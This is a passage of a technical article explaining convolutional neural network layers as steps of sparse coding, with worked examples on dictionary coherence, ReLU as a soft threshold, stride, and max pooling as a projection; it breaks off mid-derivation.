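# Convolutional neural networks as sparse coding: filter banks, ReLU and max pooling

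## Sparse coding and the parts of a convolutional layer

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer compares a set of small patterns, called filters, with the input at every position and passes on the strength of the matches. Sparse coding is a method from signal processing and neuroscience for describing a signal, such as a photograph or a sound recording, as a sum of a few elements chosen from a large set. Since 2016, several papers have argued that a convolutional layer performs one approximate step of a sparse coding algorithm, provided that its filters also serve as the elements that make up the signal.

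### Dictionaries and sparse codes

Write the signal as a vector x of n numbers. A dictionary is a matrix D with n rows and m columns, usually more columns than rows. Each column is an atom, a reference signal of length one. The model behind sparse coding is

x = Dz,

where z holds one coefficient per atom and most of the coefficients are zero. This z is the sparse code of x. Its support is the set of positions at which it is non-zero, and ‖z‖₀ stands for the number of those positions. Any algorithm that estimates the sparse code of a given signal is a pursuit.

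Papyan, Romano and colleagues, in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, give the example of an image patch of 8 × 8 pixels and a dictionary of 256 atoms. The code has 256 entries and the patch only 64 pixels, but if three atoms are enough to build the patch, six numbers describe it completely, three to identify the atoms and three for their weights. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that JPEG compression also relies on sparsity. It rewrites an image in terms of cosine waves because a few of the resulting coefficients tend to be large and the others small enough to drop.

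When there are more atoms than entries in the signal, many codes can produce the same signal. For example, with the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), every code of the form (0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t) reproduces the signal x = (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The code with the smallest sum of squares has t = ½ and is (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which uses all three atoms. The sparsest code has t = 1 and is (0, 0, 1).

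### Finding the support

Sparse coding prefers the second answer, and the ℓ0 problem states that preference formally:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to Dz = x.

Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the support. If the correct support S is known and contains k positions, least squares on the k corresponding columns, D_S, gives the values z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx, which means solving k equations in k unknowns. If S is unknown, the direct method is to try every candidate. Papyan and colleagues calculate that a signal built from 15 atoms out of 2,000 has about 2.4 × 10³⁷ candidate supports, and trying one per picosecond would take more than 10¹⁷ years. The problem is NP-hard in general, as Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) note in *Compressive Sensing*, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance.

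The usual way round is to replace the count of non-zeros by the sum of absolute values, ‖z‖₁ = Σ|zⱼ|:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

This ℓ1 relaxation, also called basis pursuit, is a convex problem that linear programming can solve. The sum Σ|zⱼ|ᵖ approaches a count of the non-zeros as p falls towards 0, but it is not convex for p below 1, so p = 1 is the closest to the count that keeps the sum convex. In the three-atom example, ‖z‖₁ equals 1.4(1 − t) + t between t = 0 and t = 1. It is smallest at t = 1, so the relaxation picks the sparsest code. For noisy signals, a squared-error penalty replaces the exact constraint, and the problem is to minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + β‖z‖₁, where β sets the weight of the ℓ1 term.

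Whether the sparsest code is unique, and whether the relaxation finds it, depends on how alike the atoms are. The simplest measure of likeness is the mutual coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-norm atoms:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |dᵢᵀdⱼ|.

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is 0 if the dictionary is orthogonal and always positive if it has more atoms than dimensions. A classical result is that a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zeros is the unique sparsest code of its signal.

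To prove this, suppose two different codes build the same signal. Their difference c then satisfies Dc = 0. Let s be the number of non-zeros in c, and let cⱼ be the largest in absolute value. The inner product of Dc with atom dⱼ is zero, so cⱼ must cancel the other s − 1 terms. Each of those has magnitude at most μ|cⱼ|, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1 and s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The two codes have at least s non-zeros between them, so they cannot both have fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2. Under the same condition, basis pursuit finds the code, as does orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time.

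In the three-atom dictionary μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, which covers only codes with a single non-zero. This limit is correct, because the signal (1, 1) has two codes with two non-zeros, d₁ + d₂ and 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃. In larger dictionaries the bound can be much stricter than necessary. Joining two orthogonal bases of a 64-dimensional space gives a coherence of at least 1/8, so the guarantee covers at most four non-zeros. Bruckstein and colleagues contrast coherence with the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. A code with fewer non-zeros than half the spark is always the unique sparsest one. For a dictionary of random Gaussian entries in 64 dimensions, the spark is 65 with probability one, so this guarantee covers up to 32 non-zeros. Coherence is still used because it can be computed by comparing atoms in pairs, whereas computing the spark is at least as hard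 as solving the ℓ0 problem.

### Thresholding, once and repeatedly

The crudest pursuit multiplies the signal by Dᵀ, which yields its inner product with every atom, and discards the small results. Hard thresholding sets every entry of size β or less to zero and leaves the others alone. Soft thresholding also shrinks the survivors by β:

S_β(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − β, 0).

(ReLU, the standard non-linearity of convolutional networks, is a one-sided version of this.)

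Thresholding is exact when the dictionary D is orthogonal. As Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) show in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, the error ‖x − Dz‖² then equals ‖Dᵀx − z‖², so each coefficient can be solved for separately. Keeping the k entries of Dᵀx that are largest in magnitude gives the best approximation with k atoms, and soft thresholding gives the exact minimum of the ℓ1-penalised problem.

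With overlapping atoms the inner products leak into one another. The response of atom j is

dⱼᵀx = zⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of zᵢ dⱼᵀdᵢ,

its own coefficient plus a share of every other active one. The signal (0.6, 0.8) has the sparse code (0, 0, 1), but its responses are (0.6, 0.8, 1.0). Soft thresholding at 0.9 finds the right support and returns (0, 0, 0.1), a value that least squares on that support would correct to 1. Thresholding at 0.5 lets all three atoms through. Leakage from a large coefficient can also exceed the response of an atom with a small one. For this reason, Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) note in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, the guarantees for thresholding depend on the ratio of the smallest to the largest coefficient and are weaker than those for basis pursuit.

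Better pursuits repeat the operation on whatever the current code fails to explain. They share one loop:

z ← T(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)).

The bracket x − Dz is the residual, the part of the signal that Dz does not yet reproduce. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives the direction in which ½‖x − Dz‖² falls fastest, so the argument of T is a gradient step. T then makes the result sparse again. If T is soft thresholding, the loop is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). If T is a projection onto the allowed sparse codes, such as keeping the k largest entries, the loop is iterative hard thresholding (IHT). Starting from z = 0, the first pass computes T(Dᵀx), which is the thresholding pursuit.

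Chou and colleagues require the largest singular value of D to be below √2 for ISTA to converge to a minimum of the penalised ℓ1 problem. Rescaling the problem always satisfies this condition, though convergence can be slow.

Even a three-atom example shows how much the later passes contribute. Its dictionary is exactly at the √2 limit, so each pass here takes half a gradient step and applies half the threshold, with β = 0.2. The first pass gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), with every atom active. Over the following passes, the third atom accounts for more and more of the signal and the other two for less. From pass 21 onwards only the third is active, and its coefficient settles at 0.8, the exact solution of the penalised problem. IHT with one permitted non-zero reaches (0, 0, 1) on the first pass, because the right atom happens to have the largest response. A single pass can therefore work very well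 or poorly, depending on how much the atoms overlap and how well the rule in T matches the true pattern of non-zeros.

### What a convolutional layer computes

For a one-dimensional signal of N numbers, a convolutional layer first slides each of its m filters along the signal and takes an inner product at every position. This produces m lists of responses, called feature maps, each about as long as the signal. If the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, each filter spans all of them and the layer adds up the contributions. The operation is linear, so a single large matrix W can represent it, with one row for each filter at each position.

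Next the layer adds a bias, typically one number per filter. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). If the bias is negative, these two steps together set weak responses to zero.

Max pooling, which not every layer has, divides the feature maps into groups, or pools, and keeps only the largest response in each. Non-overlapping pools of four shorten a feature map to a quarter of its length. The position of the kept response within its pool is called the switch.

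If four neighbouring responses are 0.2, −0.5, 1.3 and 0.4, adding a bias of −0.3 gives −0.1, −0.8, 1.0 and 0.1. ReLU then gives 0, 0, 1.0 and 0.1. If the four form one pool, max pooling passes on 1.0, and the switch records that it came from the third position.

An ordinary classification network passes the pooled values to the next layer and discards the switches, but a network that also reconstructs images from responses can keep them. In *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (2011), Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus use the switches for unpooling, which returns each pooled value to its recorded position and fills the rest of the pool with zeros. In the example, this gives 0, 0, 1.0, 0, which is sparser than the pool's original values. Unlike ordinary max pooling, their method also pools across neighbouring feature maps and selects the value with the largest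 magnitude.

### Measuring a signal and building one

The matrices W and D both contain filters, but W is used for analysis and D for synthesis. Computing Wx applies each filter to the signal x. Computing Dz multiplies each atom by its coefficient in z and adds the results to produce the signal.

Analysis computes each filter's output separately, so adding a row to W leaves the other outputs unchanged. In synthesis, an atom's coefficient can depend on which other atoms are in the dictionary. With only d₁ and d₂, the code of (0.6, 0.8) is (0.6, 0.8), but after d₃ is added, the sparsest code uses d₃ alone. A signal's code therefore has to be solved for, and in general a single matrix multiplication can't compute it.

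The correspondence between networks and sparse coding sets W = Dᵀ, so the rows of W that measure the signal are also the columns of D that build it. If x = Dz, the layer's filters return Wx = DᵀDz. For an orthogonal dictionary, DᵀD is the identity and the responses equal the code z. Otherwise, they equal z plus an error term, (DᵀD − I)z. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* that how well a layer recovers z depends on the structure of DᵀD.

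Setting W = Dᵀ is an assumption about the network. Training for classification adjusts W to reduce labelling errors, and the usual objective has no term for rebuilding the image, so experiments are needed to show whether the transposed filters can rebuild it.

### Where the idea comes from

Sparse coding of images with a learned dictionary goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 fitted dictionaries to small patches of natural images. Coding each patch separately is redundant because overlapping patches share content. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) reduced this redundancy in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* by training the filters convolutionally over large image windows. The same year, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues stacked several layers of convolutional sparse coding in *Deconvolutional Networks*, each coding the feature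 maps of the layer below, but without pooling. In December 2010, Zeiler and Fergus alternated convolutional sparse coding with max pooling in *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*.

By 2011, one algorithm combined these parts. In the version by Zeiler and colleagues, each iteration takes a gradient step, shrinks small coefficients to zero, and then pools and unpools to keep only the maxima. The model runs ten iterations per layer on every image. But Zeiler and colleagues presented it as a new kind of network, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, which apply their filters to the image rather than to the feature maps.

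The claim about ordinary networks came later, in a 2016 preprint by Papyan and colleagues (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2017). They matched convolution, bias and ReLU to a thresholding pursuit, and a stack of such layers to a stack of pursuits. They explicitly left pooling to later work, arguing that other researchers had replaced it with convolutions that take larger steps between positions, without losing accuracy on several image tasks, and that the residual network, then the best image classifier, had only one pooling layer.

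Gilbert and colleagues proposed a model that includes max pooling to explain why an image can be reconstructed fairly well from the responses inside a network not trained for reconstruction. In their model, filtering is the gradient step of iterative hard thresholding (IHT), starting from zero, and pooling followed by unpooling is the projection, so a layer amounts to one iteration. More iterations would improve the code but would correspond to a recurrent network, a case they set aside. They proved their results for a single layer with random Gaussian filters and used experiments to study trained filters.

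## Convolution and ReLU as one thresholding step over a dictionary of shifted filters

A convolutional layer with negative biases and no pooling computes exactly one thresholding step. How close that step comes to the sparse code depends on how much the atoms overlap, and some atoms in a dictionary of shifted filters overlap a great deal.

### The filter bank as a matrix

The signal x has N numbers, and each of the m filters has n numbers, where n is much smaller than N. Placing a filter at one position and setting the remaining N − n entries to zero gives one atom. Shifting the filter by one position gives the next, so each filter supplies N atoms. A filter that runs past the end of the signal wraps around to the beginning. Papyan and colleagues use this periodic convention to avoid special cases at the borders. Practical networks usually pad the input with zeros instead.

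Side by side, the N shifts of the i-th filter form a square matrix Cᵢ, in which each column repeats the previous one a row lower. A matrix with this pattern is circulant. It is also banded, because its non-zeros fill a diagonal band only n entries wide. The convolutional dictionary joins the matrices of all m filters:

D = [C₁ C₂ … Cₘ].

Multiplication by D adds up scaled copies of the filters at their positions, and multiplication by Dᵀ gives the layer's feature maps before the bias. (Deep learning software calls this second operation convolution. Strictly speaking it is cross-correlation, and multiplication by D is the convolution.)

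D has N rows and Nm columns, so there are m times as many atoms as samples. For a 256 × 256 pixel image and 64 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, D has 65,536 rows and about 4.2 million columns. However, its nonzero entries all come from only 4,096 filter weights, and software never has to store the full matrix. For images, each Cᵢ consists of circulant blocks arranged in a circulant pattern, but nothing else changes.

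A small case can be written out in full. Let the signal have length 6, and let the two filters be a = (1, 1)/√2, which adds neighbouring samples, and b = (1, −1)/√2, which subtracts them. Write a₁ for filter a placed at position 1, and so on. Multiplied by √2, the dictionary is:

| Sample | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | a₆ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ | b₅ | b₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
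| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The test signal is x = 3a₁ + 2b₄, or about (2.12, 2.12, 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). Its sparse code has twelve entries, two of them non-zero.

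### Why neighbouring atoms are correlated

Atoms that share no samples have an inner product of zero. Neighbouring shifts of one filter share all but one of their samples, and if the filter varies slowly, their values on the shared samples are nearly equal. The extreme case is a constant filter, whose n entries all equal 1/√n. Its inner product with a copy of itself shifted by s positions is (n − s)/n. For n = 11, this is 0.91 for a shift of one position and 0.55 for a shift of five. In the small example, a₁ᵀa₂ = ½ and b₁ᵀb₂ = −½. The two filters are orthogonal at the same position, but a₁ᵀb₂ = ½, and the mutual coherence μ of the dictionary is ½.

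Simon and Elad (2019) argue in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* that this is a real obstacle to convolutional sparse coding (CSC) of photographs. Photographs consist mostly of smooth regions with occasional texture, so a dictionary that builds them from few atoms needs smooth filters. But smooth filters resemble their own shifts, which raises the coherence, and high coherence allows very few non-zeros. Simon and Elad use this conflict to explain why CSC does well at combining several images of a scene and at increasing resolution but falls far behind patch-by-patch coding at removing noise. The successful methods first split off the smooth part of the image and code only the remaining detail, for which the filters are not smooth.

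The effect also appears in the codes. Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018), in *Variations on the CSC model*, coded a standard test photograph by ℓ1 minimisation with 64 cosine filters of 8 × 8 pixels. The code relied mostly on the constant filter. Most positions in the image had at most one active filter, and about 70% had none. When they coded each patch separately, to the same overall accuracy, the codes used a much more varied set of filters. They also compared the codes of two crops of an image, offset by four pixels. The codes differed even after they corrected for the shift, most noticeably in smooth regions, because the choice between near-identical atoms depended on the position of the crop's distant border.

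A convolutional layer avoids this instability because it computes each response from a single patch, so moving the crop only moves the responses, except near the border. But it still has difficulty distinguishing neighboring shifts of a filter. If all six samples of a signal equal 1, filter a responds with √2 at every position. Three atoms are enough to represent the signal, which equals √2(a₁ + a₃ + a₅), but any single threshold keeps either all six shifts of a or none of them.

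### Counting non-zeros per stripe

For a convolutional dictionary, the classical guarantee for codes with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zeros is nearly worthless, because μ cannot be very small. With m filters of length n,

μ ≥ √((m − 1)/(m(2n − 1) − 1)),

which is close to 1/√(2n) if there are many filters. The guarantee therefore covers a number of non-zeros of order √n at best. The length N of the signal does not appear, so the limit is the same for a second of sound as for an hour of it.

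Elad's *A Tale of Signal Modeling Evolution* gives 0.063 as the smallest possible coherence for two filters of length 64, which allows about eight non-zeros in the entire signal. In their 2018 review, Papyan and colleagues get seven for two filters of length 200, under a stricter condition that also covers noise. They call such a statement meaningless, which seems right because a model that allows only about eight short clicks in an hour of sound is not useful.

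The problem is that the number of non-zeros in the whole signal does not depend on where they are. Two atoms at opposite ends of a recording share no samples and cannot be confused, but they add as much to the global count as two that overlap. Forty non-zeros are very hard to decode when crowded into one patch, but easy when spread over a long signal so that each falls in a separate patch.

In *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017) therefore count locally. A patch of n samples overlaps the atoms that start at 2n − 1 different positions, from n − 1 before the patch's first sample to n − 1 after it. With m filters, these atoms have (2n − 1)m coefficients, which form the patch's stripe. In the small example, the patch of samples 2 and 3 overlaps the atoms starting at positions 1, 2 and 3, so its stripe holds six coefficients. Stripes are much larger in two dimensions.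 For filters of n × n pixels, Rey-Otero and colleagues give the size as (2n − 1)²m, which is 14,400 coefficients for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels and their 64 cosine filters.

The new measure of sparsity, written ‖z‖₀,∞, is the number of non-zeros in the densest stripe. The guarantee keeps its old form: if

‖z‖₀,∞ < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other code of the same signal has a densest stripe as sparse as that of z. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both find z under this condition, although neither algorithm uses stripes.

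The proof for the global count needs only a small change. In that proof, c is the difference between two codes, and its other entries must cancel its largest entry, cⱼ, in the inner product with atom dⱼ. Only atoms that overlap dⱼ contribute to that inner product, and their coefficients all lie in the stripe centred on dⱼ. So c must have at least 1 + 1/μ non-zeros in that stripe, and the two codes cannot both have fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) there.

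With k non-zeros per stripe, the whole signal can have about kN/(2n − 1) non-zeros, which grows with N. In the small example, μ = ½ gives a limit of 1.5. The signal x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ has two non-zeros, so it exceeds the limit when they are counted globally but meets it when they are counted per stripe, because positions 1 and 4 are too far apart to fall in the same stripe. For a signal of length 600 with the same two filters, the global count allows one non-zero and the local count allows 200. The limit can't be any looser for these filters, because a₁ − a₂ = b₁ + b₂ gives one signal two different codes, each with two neighbouring non-zeros.

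The local limit is still conservative in larger dictionaries. Papyan, Sulam and Elad designed two filters of length 64 with a coherence of 0.09, for which the theory guarantees recovery with up to six non-zeros per stripe. They then generated random codes with between 1 and 300 non-zeros for signals of length 640, and ran 500 trials for each number of non-zeros. Both pursuits recovered codes with well over six non-zeros per stripe. Bounds based on coherence are normally conservative because they have to hold for the worst arrangement of atoms.

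A refined version of the bound uses a separate coherence μₛ for atoms s positions apart. It weights each non-zero in a stripe by the μₛ for its distance from the centre, and requires the sum to stay below (1 + μ₀)/2. Papyan and colleagues prove that this condition is at least as good as the plain count if the strongest correlation in the dictionary is between two filters at the same position. Smooth filters tend to break that assumption, because they correlate most strongly with copies of themselves at neighbouring positions. In the small example, μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = ½, and x satisfies the plain count but narrowly fails the refined condition.

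### ReLU as a one-sided soft threshold

Thresholding starts from the responses v = Dᵀx and looks for a code that stays close to them while paying a price β for every unit of coefficient. If coefficients cannot be negative, the problem is to

minimise ½‖z − v‖² + β Σ zⱼ subject to z ≥ 0.

Every coefficient has its own term in this sum, so each can be solved for separately. The derivative of ½(z − v)² + βz is z − v + β, which is zero at z = v − β. If v is larger than β, that point is the minimum. Otherwise the expression only rises as z increases from 0, and the minimum is at 0. The solution is therefore the non-negative soft threshold

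S⁺_β(v) = max(v − β, 0) = ReLU(v − β).

Inserting the responses gives

S⁺_β(Dᵀx) = ReLU(Dᵀx − β).

A convolutional layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). This is identical to the thresholding step ReLU(Dᵀx − β), where D is the dictionary and β is the threshold, if W = Dᵀ and b = −β. The bias is therefore the negative of the threshold. Papyan and colleagues note that Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015.

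Real layers differ from this formula in a few ways, most of them harmless. A network learns a separate bias for each filter, which amounts to a separate price βⱼ in the sum above. Its filters also rarely have unit length. If a filter is c times a unit-length atom d, then

ReLU(c dᵀx + b) = c ReLU(dᵀx + b/c),

so the effective threshold is −b/c, and the output is c times too large. A positive bias is a more serious departure. With a bias of +0.3, the layer outputs 0.3 even where the filter does not respond at all, and that is no longer thresholding. Nothing in ordinary training forces the biases to be negative.

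ReLU also discards every negative response, however strong. If the test signal were 3a₁ − 2b₄, the response of b₄ would be −2, and ReLU would set it to zero. A second filter −b solves this problem, because its response at position 4 is +2. In general, any code can be split into its positive part z₊ and the size of its negative part z₋, so that z = z₊ − z₋ and

x = Dz₊ + (−D)z₋.

This is a non-negative code over the dictionary [D, −D], which contains each filter and its mirror image in sign. Restricting codes to non-negative values therefore loses no signals, but it can double the number of filters. The outputs of a pair recombine into the ordinary two-sided threshold:

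S_β(v) = ReLU(v − β) − ReLU(−v − β).

The relevant coherence is that of D, because a pair of filters computes the two-sided threshold over D. The doubled dictionary has a coherence of 1, since d and −d have an inner product of −1, so a bound based on its coherence would be useless.

### When a single step finds the support

For a single layer, the main guarantee is Lemma 9 of the 2016 paper by Papyan and colleagues. It concerns the two-sided soft threshold and allows for noise. Suppose the layer receives y = Dz + e, where no patch of the noise e has a length (the square root of its sum of squares) greater than ε. Let k be the number of non-zeros in the densest stripe of z, and let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest absolute values among its non-zero coefficients. If

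k < ½(1 + z_min/(μ z_max)) − ε/(μ z_max),

then there are thresholds β for which S_β(Dᵀy) has exactly the same support as z.

The proof compares the weakest response of an atom that belongs to the signal with the strongest response of one that does not. An active atom responds with its own coefficient, at least z_min in size, plus interference. Only active atoms in the same stripe can interfere, and there are at most k − 1 others, each contributing no more than μ z_max. The noise contributes at most ε, because an atom of length one covers a single patch. The response is therefore at least

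z_min − (k − 1)μ z_max − ε.

An inactive atom has no coefficient of its own, but up to k active atoms can interfere with it. Its response is at most

kμ z_max + ε.

Any β between these two values separates the active atoms from the rest. The condition on k requires the first value to be larger than the second.

The same argument covers a one-sided ReLU if the true coefficients are positive, since the active atoms then have positive responses. It also covers fully connected layers, where every filter spans the whole input, so there is only one stripe and the local count equals the global count.

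For x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ without noise, k = 1, μ = ½, z_min = 2 and z_max = 3. The condition reads 1 < 7/6, so it holds. Active atoms respond with at least 2 and inactive ones with at most 1.5, which leaves any threshold between 1.5 and 2. With β = 1.6, the layer computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of a | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| After bias and ReLU | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
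| Response of b | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The recovered support is correct. The bounds are also tight in this case, because the largest inactive response is 1.5, half of the largest coefficient, and the smallest active response is 2. Noise narrows the gap between these responses from both sides and closes it at ε = 0.25.

### Large coefficients can hide small ones

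The ratio z_min/z_max appears in the condition because interference grows with the largest coefficient, and the smallest coefficient must be distinguishable from that interference. If the coefficient of b₄ is reduced from 2 to 1, the signal becomes 3a₁ + b₄. Then b₄ responds with 1, but a₂, a₆ and b₂ still respond with 1.5 because they overlap a₁, so no threshold can keep b₄ and reject the other three. The uniqueness guarantee holds because it depends only on where the non-zeros are, so basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit still find the correct code.

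The loss can be large in bigger dictionaries too. For the two designed filters with a coherence of 0.09, thresholding has a guarantee for up to six non-zeros per stripe if all the coefficients have the same size, as many as the better pursuits. The guarantee drops to three if the largest coefficient is twice the smallest, and to one if it is ten times the smallest.

In 2016, Papyan and colleagues suggested that this weakness might come partly from their worst-case analysis and matter less in practice. In their 2018 review, they write that the sensitivity is not an artefact of the analysis and that thresholding is known to suffer from it. The signal 3a₁ + b₄ supports the later view, because thresholding actually fails on it. The earlier remark still partly applies to the exact numbers, because the bound assumes that every interfering atom has the largest coefficient and the largest possible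 correlation, and that all the contributions add up instead of partly cancelling.

A layer can also find the correct support when a signal breaks the lemma's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the code of 3a₁ + 2a₂ has two non-zeros in one stripe, more than the lemma allows. The two active atoms respond with 4 and 3.5, because the interference between them happens to strengthen both responses. Every other response is at most 1.5 in size, so a threshold of 1.6 finds the support.

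### Why the values stay wrong

Even with the correct support, the output values differ from the true coefficients. In the example they are 1.4 and 0.4 instead of 3 and 2. Both are too small by exactly the threshold, because a₁ and b₄ do not overlap and so do not interfere with each other. Subtracting the threshold from both also changes the ratio of the first coefficient to the second from 1.5 to 3.5.

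In general, when the lemma's conditions hold, the error in any coefficient is at most

β + (k − 1)μ z_max + ε.

Lowering the threshold reduces the first term, but the threshold must stay above kμ z_max + ε to keep the inactive atoms out. A dictionary with more overlap, or a signal with more crowded stripes, therefore needs a higher threshold, which shrinks the coefficients more. In the example, any threshold guaranteed to work shrinks each coefficient by at least 1.5.

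Hard thresholding leaves the surviving responses unchanged, so β no longer contributes to the error. It would return exactly 3 and 2 for the test signal, but 4 and 3.5 for 3a₁ + 2a₂, because each response includes half of the other atom's coefficient. ReLU returns 2.4 and 1.9 for 3a₁ + 2a₂, which happen to be closer to the true coefficients.

Papyan and colleagues suggest that networks may use ReLU, even though hard thresholding has the better guarantee, because ReLU makes training easier. Hard thresholding jumps at the threshold, which could make the filters harder to learn.

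A least-squares step on the support S would correct both kinds of error, because it accounts for the overlap between the active atoms. For 3a₁ + 2a₂, the equations are z₁ + ½z₂ = 4 and ½z₁ + z₂ = 3.5, which give z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2. But the matrix of these equations, D_SᵀD_S, depends on which atoms are active and so changes with the input, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters to every input. Papyan and colleagues leave the step out of their analysis because existing networks do not contain it. Repeating the thresholding step on the residual can also improve the values, but it takes more than one pass.

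### What stride changes

Many networks apply their filters only at every q-th position, where q is the stride, usually to save computation. In the sparse coding picture, stride removes atoms from the dictionary. Papyan and colleagues point out that this has two effects besides saving computation.

The first is lower coherence, because the remaining shifts of a filter are at least q positions apart and overlap less. For a constant filter of length 11, the largest inner product between shifts falls from 0.91 at stride 1 to 0.45 at stride 6, and to zero at stride 11. Simon and Elad therefore propose using stride to allow smooth filters without excessive coherence.

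Each patch now overlaps fewer atoms, so its stripe also shrinks, from (2n − 1)m coefficients to (2⌈n/q⌉ − 1)m, where ⌈n/q⌉ is n/q rounded up. The theory thus allows more non-zeros among fewer coefficients. In one of their experiments, Papyan and colleagues use a single wavelet filter of length 29 with a stride of 6. The coherence is only 0.00024, and a stripe has 9 coefficients instead of 57. Thresholding still finds the correct support when 8 of those 9 coefficients are non-zero.

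The price is that the signal's patterns have to start at the positions that remain. With stride 2, the small example keeps a₁, a₃, a₅, b₁, b₃ and b₅. These six atoms are orthonormal, so the responses are the exact code and interference disappears. Even the constant signal, which defeated thresholding at stride 1, now gets the right three atoms. But the test signal x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ contains b₄, which is no longer in the dictionary. The only way to build it from what is left is

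2b₄ = a₃ − a₅ − b₃ − b₅,

and the code of x grows from two non-zeros to five. With the old threshold of 1.6, only a₁ survives, and the layer loses the b₄ part of the signal altogether, nearly a third of its energy. Starting the grid at position 2 instead brings b₄ back but removes a₁, so neither grid contains both of the atoms that x needs.

Simon and Elad deal with this by coding the signal q times, once for each starting position of the grid, and averaging the results. Images require q² runs. A standard strided layer uses a single grid that doesn't depend on the input.

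## How max pooling selects the support of the sparse code

Max pooling, like stride, keeps one response from each group of neighbouring positions. Stride always keeps the same position in the group, whereas max pooling keeps the one with the largest response, which depends on the input. If the responses are rough estimates of a sparse code, this selection determines which atoms may be active.

### Zeroing and shrinking

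Gilbert and colleagues split max pooling into two steps. The first selects the support by setting every response in a pool to zero except the largest. The second removes the zeros, which shrinks the feature map and loses only the positions of the remaining responses. Unpooling uses the switches to restore those positions, so pooling followed by unpooling has the same effect as the first step alone.

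PyTorch's *MaxUnpool2d* function performs this kind of unpooling. Its output again has one entry per atom, so it can serve as a code z, and multiplying z by D gives a signal.

### The nearest code with one non-zero per pool

Let v = Dᵀx be the responses, and let the pools partition the coefficients. A code is allowed if it has no negative coefficients and at most one non-zero coefficient in each pool (one-per-pool sparsity). The projection of v onto the allowed codes is the allowed code z that minimizes ‖z − v‖².

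Because no two pools share a coefficient, the squared distance is a sum with one term per pool, and each pool can be solved separately. If a pool's only non-zero is at position j and has the value t ≥ 0, the pool contributes

(t − vⱼ)² + Σ over i ≠ j of vᵢ².

The best value is t = max(vⱼ, 0), which leaves

Σ vᵢ² − max(vⱼ, 0)².

The distance is smallest when vⱼ is the largest response in the pool. The projection therefore keeps the largest response if it is positive and sets everything else to zero, which is the same operation as ReLU followed by the zeroing step of max pooling. If two responses tie for the maximum, keeping either one gives an equally near vector, so the projection is not unique.

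If coefficients may have either sign, the same calculation gives t = vⱼ, and the projection keeps the response with the largest magnitude. From a pool containing 1 and −2, it keeps −2, while ReLU and max pooling keep 1. Adding a negated copy −d of each filter d removed this difference for thresholding, but for pooling it does so only if d and −d share a pool. If they are in separate pools, the layer keeps both the strongest positive and strongest negative responses of d, so the filter can have two non-zeros.

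Wang, Ling and Huang (2015), in *Learning Deep ℓ0 Encoders*, had already used pooling and unpooling explicitly as a projection, but onto a different set of codes. Their version keeps the M largest entries of the whole code and records their positions as switches. Ordinary max pooling keeps the largest entry in each pool, so it can discard a strong response that shares a pool with a stronger one, and keep a weak response whose pool holds nothing stronger.

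*A totally unimodular view of structured sparsity* (El Halabi and Cevher, 2014) calls one-per-pool sparsity a group knapsack model, because it limits how many coefficients in each group can be active, for example to one. The paper contrasts this with the more common group models, in which the coefficients of a group tend to be active together.

### One step of an optimisation method

The bias fits into the same calculation. Let every unit of coefficient cost β, as it did for ReLU, and

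minimise ½‖z − Dᵀx‖² + β Σ zⱼ

over non-negative codes with at most one non-zero per pool. A pool with its non-zero t at position j now contributes

½(t − vⱼ)² + βt + ½ Σ over i ≠ j of vᵢ².

The best value is t = max(vⱼ − β, 0), which leaves

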